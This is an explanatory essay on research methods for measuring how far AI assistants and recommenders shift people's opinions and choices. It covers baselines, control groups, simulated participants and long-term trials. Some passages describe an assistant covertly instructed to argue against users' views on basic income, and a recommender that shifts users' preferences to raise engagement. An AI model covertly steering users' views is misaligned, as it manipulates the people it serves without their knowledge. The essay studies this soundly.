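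The fault is easy to see if the software records how long each person spends between reading about the decision and choosing. The times are harder to interpret, because within a group, people who take longer may just be less sure. More time also doesn't always mean more change. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who knew the chatbot's aim spent longer in the conversation than those who didn't, but their views moved half as far.

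A timed wait or a placebo conversation can make the silent condition last as long as the conversation with the agent. During a wait, though, people with nothing to do may leave, check their messages or consult a chatbot. The browser can record whether the survey stays in view, although Xu and Malkin found that tab switching alone is a poor sign of AI use. To test whether the wait affects choices, the researcher can give it to a random half of the silent group and let the rest choose immediately. If the two halves' choices differ by no more than a few points, the extra time is unlikely to explain a large measured influence.

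### Reusing an old baseline

Silent participants cost money, so a researcher who has already measured a baseline rate may want to reuse it. The old rate is good enough for planning sample sizes. It can be used to calculate influence only if the wording, options, stakes and source of participants are the same and opinion on the decision is stable. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested an AI's arguments 3 to 11 days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Views about such a recent shooting could change within days, so the study needed control groups that ran at the same time as the AI conversations.

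Medical researchers have studied this problem closely. Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, reviewed 43 papers on methods for reusing control patients and 37 guidelines from US and European regulators. In 30 of the guidelines, regulators raised the concern that old and new patients might not be comparable. In 12, they accepted older controls for rare diseases, where new patients are hard to find. Persuasion researchers can seldom justify older controls on those grounds, because silent participants are easy to find.

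In one method from the review, the researcher recruits a small new control group, tests whether it differs from the old one, and combines the two if the test finds no difference. In the interest-rate example, suppose the researcher has 400 silent participants from March, when 30% wanted Account B, and adds 100 in May, when 40% do. The test would miss this difference more than half the time. The combined baseline rate would then be about 32%, and the estimate of the agent's influence would be 8 points too high. Most of the papers instead give the old data less weight, which limits the error but doesn't remove it.

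Researchers can defend leaving out the control group when the main comparison doesn't need one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory or one that argued against it. It had no group without persuasion, because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted about something else. Any drift in belief that would have happened anyway cancels out when the two AIs are compared. The effect of each AI on its own is less certain, because the participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, and unsure people may drift more than committed believers do.

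### Simulated participants

A cheaper idea is to have a language model simulate the silent group. The researcher gives the model details about each person, such as age, education and personality, and asks what that person would choose.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 391 people in the UK. Participants gave their views on basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six models then simulated each person. When the models knew the person's first answer, five of the six showed no overall bias in predicting the second, although the average error was still 0.6 to 0.8 of a step on a five-step scale. All six failed when they had to produce the first answer themselves. That answer is an unprompted preference, which is what a simulated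 baseline has to predict. More capable models didn't consistently do better.

Simulated people are also too easy to persuade. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) had chatbots promote environmentally friendly behaviour to real people, simulated copies of those people and invented characters. After a chat that wasn't personalised, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among the real people, 5 among the copies and 10 among the invented characters. Automated respondents in the agent's group could therefore inflate its measured influence, not just add noise.

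*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate simulations, describes a more encouraging test, in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at about 0.85 to 0.94. But a correlation can be high even when every prediction is far too large. If the true effects are 2, 5 and 10 points and the model predicts 4, 10 and 20, the correlation is a perfect 1. A researcher could use a simulation like that to pick the most promising of several experiments, but not to measure influence.

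Simulations may also fail to rank persuasion strategies correctly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people who had reported whether an online argument changed their mind. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, so a simulated test comparing evidence with stories would probably favour evidence.

For now, simulated people can't replace a live silent group, but they can help researchers prepare one. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to find faulty questions. It examines the models' reasoning to check whether simulated people from different backgrounds understand a question the same way. If half of them take "lock your money away" to mean a safe, the researcher can fix the wording before real people see it.

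### A checklist for published studies

- What did the control group do while the others talked to the agent, and for how long?
- Did people in every condition come from the same source, over the same dates, with random assignment?
- How many people started and finished in each condition? If the gap in dropout is large compared with the claimed influence, does the paper give bounds?
- Does the paper give the number who chose the target option in each group?
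- Where did the participants come from, and did anyone check for outside AI use?
- Could people in the agent's group have guessed the aim more easily than people in the control group?
- Did real people in the same experiment supply the baseline, or does it come from an earlier study or a simulation?
- Do the group sizes, exclusions and main measure match a plan filed before the data came in?

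## Measuring influence over weeks of ordinary use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, which left little time for the silent group's preferences to change. Over several weeks, the baseline rate can shift during the experiment, as it did between March and May in the interest-rate example. If a bank failure made people nervous about locking their money away, Account B's share in the silent group might fall from 30% to 20% over eight weeks. An assistant that kept its users at 30% would seem to have had no effect compared with the first week, although it had raised B's share by 10 percentage points relative to the silent group in week eight.

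Opinions can also change as people get used to an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a language model on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model had personal information about the user, while a control version had none. People's views of how competent, useful and close the AI seemed changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated contact rather than personalisation. Without the control version, the researchers could have mistaken the effects of repeated contact for effects of personalisation.

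Even an up-to-date baseline doesn't show what people would think if they had never used AI. People in the silent group who asked a chatbot about savings last month have already heard its advice. For example, 20% of people might choose B in a world without chatbots, 30% after earlier chatbot use, and 35% after talking to the agent. The experiment would correctly measure the agent's effect as 5 points, but that figure wouldn't include the 10 points that AI had already added.

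### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose assistant for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. They paid them to do weekly tasks with it for four weeks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone.

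| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the person's earlier view of UBI when an opening arose | Placebo, about autumn |
| Single-shot | 632 | Unmodified | Overt persuasion about UBI |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Placebo, about autumn |

The stealth instruction told the model to add one or two sentences about UBI, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. The researchers paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week, on any subject. The weekly surveys included one question about UBI. The final survey included three, which participants answered both before and after the conversation in the table's last column.

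The four weeks before assignment gave participants time to get used to the assistant, as they would with a real one, and provided a measure of how much opinions could change without any persuasion about UBI. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, although part of the rise may be due to differences in who answered each survey. At the end of the experiment, trust in the stealth group was about the same as in the other two groups.

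Stealth persuasion moved views of universal basic income (UBI) by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued, compared with the other two groups combined. One overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the stealth effect corresponds to a change of about 1 percentage point in the share in favour, and the overt effect to about 21.

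The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The weekly surveys showed no significant effect in any week and no sign that the effect grew over time, though answering every week may have encouraged people to repeat their earlier answers.

The assistant always argued against people's earlier views, so in a study with no control group, regression to the mean would have looked like persuasion. Velez and colleagues avoided this by scoring everyone's change in opinion the same way, including people whose assistant never argued for anything. News about UBI during the eight weeks would also have reached all three groups.

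Comparing the single-shot and control groups provides a further check, because both used the same unmodified assistant until the final conversation. Their views should therefore have differed only by chance, and the difference was −0.009 standard deviations. A large gap would have pointed to faulty randomisation, uneven dropout or an unlucky draw, any of which could also have produced a false stealth effect. The small gap also supported combining the two groups into a larger control group, which made the stealth estimate more precise.

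However, the check's interval runs from −0.055 to 0.037, so it could easily have missed a fault large enough to create an effect of 0.034. The dropout figures are more reassuring, because 81% of each group answered the final survey.

### Assignment and exposure

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had had a conversation that touched on UBI. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggestions for conversations about money on the home page. They did this in all three groups, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, the share had reached 60%. They estimate that this would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace.

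The figure of 0.034 is therefore the effect of assigning someone to the stealth assistant, averaged over people who met the topic and people who didn't. If the instruction had no effect on the 40% who never met it, then

0.034 = 0.60 × effect on people who met the topic + 0.40 × 0

and the effect on people who met the topic is 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations.

The zero is an assumption that statisticians call the exclusion restriction. It would be wrong if the instruction also changed what the assistant said about jobs or taxes in conversations that never mentioned UBI. The calculation also treats every mention of UBI as persuasion, although the assistant sometimes hedged. In their preregistered version, Velez and colleagues counted only people who had heard the assistant argue its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share who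 had heard such an argument by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068, with an interval from zero to 0.136. This version assumes that the hedged mentions had no effect.

Both estimates are less than a fifth of the overt effect. Limited exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the remaining factor of about five comes from the message's smaller effect on the people it reached. One likely reason is that the assistant devoted a median of 54 words to UBI in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an overt one.

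It is less clear whether more exposure would have increased the effect. Velez and colleagues used people's conversations from before the treatment to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. However, if each persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the effects would have been about 0.05 in the top third and 0.02 in the bottom third, a difference the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

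Timing may also explain part of the gap. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, but someone in the stealth group might have last heard about UBI weeks earlier. Before the UBI experiment, the researchers paid people on the same platform to discuss social media and mental health with an assistant that argued social media is good for mental health. Compared with a balanced assistant, it moved views by 0.17 standard deviations at the time, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

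If the overt UBI effect faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.06 after nine weeks, close to the stealth effect. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first to measure how long both effects lasted, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

### How far the result reaches

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into overtly persuasive conversations. Their experiment supports this for the kind of campaign they tested, in which a company quietly adds one instruction to its assistant. Even this campaign risked losing the company users, because people in the stealth group were more likely than the control group to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it.

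The experiment covered one policy, UBI, over eight weeks. Velez and colleagues chose it partly because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. They also made exposure more likely than usual by paying for conversations and suggesting topics. Other features could have led them to underestimate the effect. The instruction was deliberately subtle, and nobody trained the models to be more persuasive. Participants had used the assistant for only a month beforehand, and they knew they might encounter persuasive information.

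The experiment also cannot show how ordinary assistants influence people compared with no AI. The control group used an ordinary assistant for the whole eight weeks, so comparing the groups cancels out any influence that the modified and unmodified versions shared. The same happens whenever the control is a neutral assistant. Such influence is plausible, because Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events shifted people's social and political opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade.

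### Giving some people access and others none

To measure the total influence of an ordinary assistant, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. Such trials are still rare, and even fewer measure opinions or choices. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran for a month in 2025 at a hospital in Sichuan, China. When patients booked online with certain doctors, software gave a random half of them a link to a medical chatbot. The analysis covered 11,666 completed visits.

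Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Both changes match the chatbot's advice. It usually gave warnings when it discussed medicines, but 94.5% of the time it recommended tests without reservation.

Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. Dividing the effects of offering access by that share, as with the UBI experiment, puts the effect of using the chatbot at about −27 points for prescriptions and +16 for tests. These figures apply to people who chose to use it, who were younger and more often men. They are also valid only if the offer had no effect on patients who didn't use the chatbot. The hospital also sent patients a message encouraging them to try it before their visit. If that message alone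 made some people question their prescriptions, the estimated effect of using the chatbot is too large.

The control group could also have changed during the month. A doctor who saw many patients prepared by AI might have started prescribing less to everyone, which would have lowered the baseline rate and hidden some of the chatbot's influence. Chen and colleagues therefore randomly chose a third of the doctors to see no patients with access to the chatbot. Patients without access had similar outcomes whichever set of doctors they saw, so there was no sign of this problem. The researchers also chose a hospital with many rural patients who had little experience of AI, so few people in the control group were likely to be consulting their own chatbot, though such places will become harder to find.

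In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied voting, but their control group had an official voter guide. Before the November 2024 election, they randomly gave 1,463 people in California either the guide or a chatbot that answered questions from it. While people could consult their source, those with the chatbot got 89% of the harder questions right, compared with 76% for those with the guide. A week later, without either source, the two groups scored about the same.

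The trial found no clear effect on whether or how people voted, but 38% of participants had dropped out by the post-election survey. Only about one in seven returned to their source in the week after the first session, so the trial provides little evidence about regular use.

A longer trial still needs a group without access to the AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked groups of participants to chat with ChatGPT every day for 28 days about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Comparing these groups can show whether the topic mattered, but not how people's preferences would have changed over the same four weeks without ChatGPT.

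### Taking AI away

Researchers can also start with regular users and stop some of them from using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. The study didn't measure opinions, but a researcher could use the same design to test whether people choose savings accounts differently after two weeks without AI.

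The design has problems with dropout and compliance. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the last survey of the main study, compared with 74% in the one-day group. Money may explain the difference, since the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for giving up AI and the one-day group only $5.71. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished, 19% had used AI when they weren't supposed to, which would tend to make the effect look smaller. The study also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it left out those who would find it hardest to do without.

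A more basic difficulty is that stopping may not undo the effects of earlier use. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, although about three times as many users had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

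Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see after switching it off. The two groups had chosen their original feeds, so differences between them could also explain some of the result. But if AI assistants have similar lasting effects, a trial that removes the assistants for two weeks could find no change in opinions even though years of use had changed those opinions.

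### Natural preference change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same question for recommender systems, which decide what videos, posts or products people see. People's tastes change anyway, so a change in taste doesn't by itself show that a recommender caused it. The researchers propose comparing the observed change with natural preference change, which is how the person's preferences would have developed without the recommender steering them.

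The ideal baseline would be the path taken by a person who could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody can observe such a person, so Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that shows random items instead. A random feed still influences people, because it shows them more of whatever the catalogue has most of, but it isn't designed to steer them.

A trial could measure the average natural change by giving some people the random feed. Carroll and colleagues wanted to predict the effects of a new recommender before anyone used it, from records of what existing users had seen and clicked. This requires two things:

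- a model of how preferences lead to clicks, because the records don't show preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues assume the form of this model.
- an estimate of how preferences change in response to what people see, which they train a neural network to learn from the records.

They can then simulate the same users with the new recommender and with the random feed. To compare the two paths, they take the items people choose with the new recommender and value them twice:

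gap = value under the preferences people end up with − value of the same items under their natural preferences

In one simulation, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 when people's choices were judged by the preferences they had at the time. It scored −1.09 when the choices were judged by the preferences people would have developed naturally, which means they would on balance have disliked what they chose. After the researchers changed the training to penalise moving people away from their natural and initial preferences, the scores were 5.28 and 4.57.

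Carroll and colleagues used only simulated users, and designed the simulation so that changing people's preferences would increase engagement. With real people, they could check the predicted clicks but not the preferences behind them, and earlier recommenders would already have influenced the people whose records they used. An assistant that writes its own answers also has no catalogue from which to show people random items. Following a silent group over the same weeks avoids the need to model preferences, but it gives only the average natural change and can't be used to predict the effect of an assistant that nobody has used yet.
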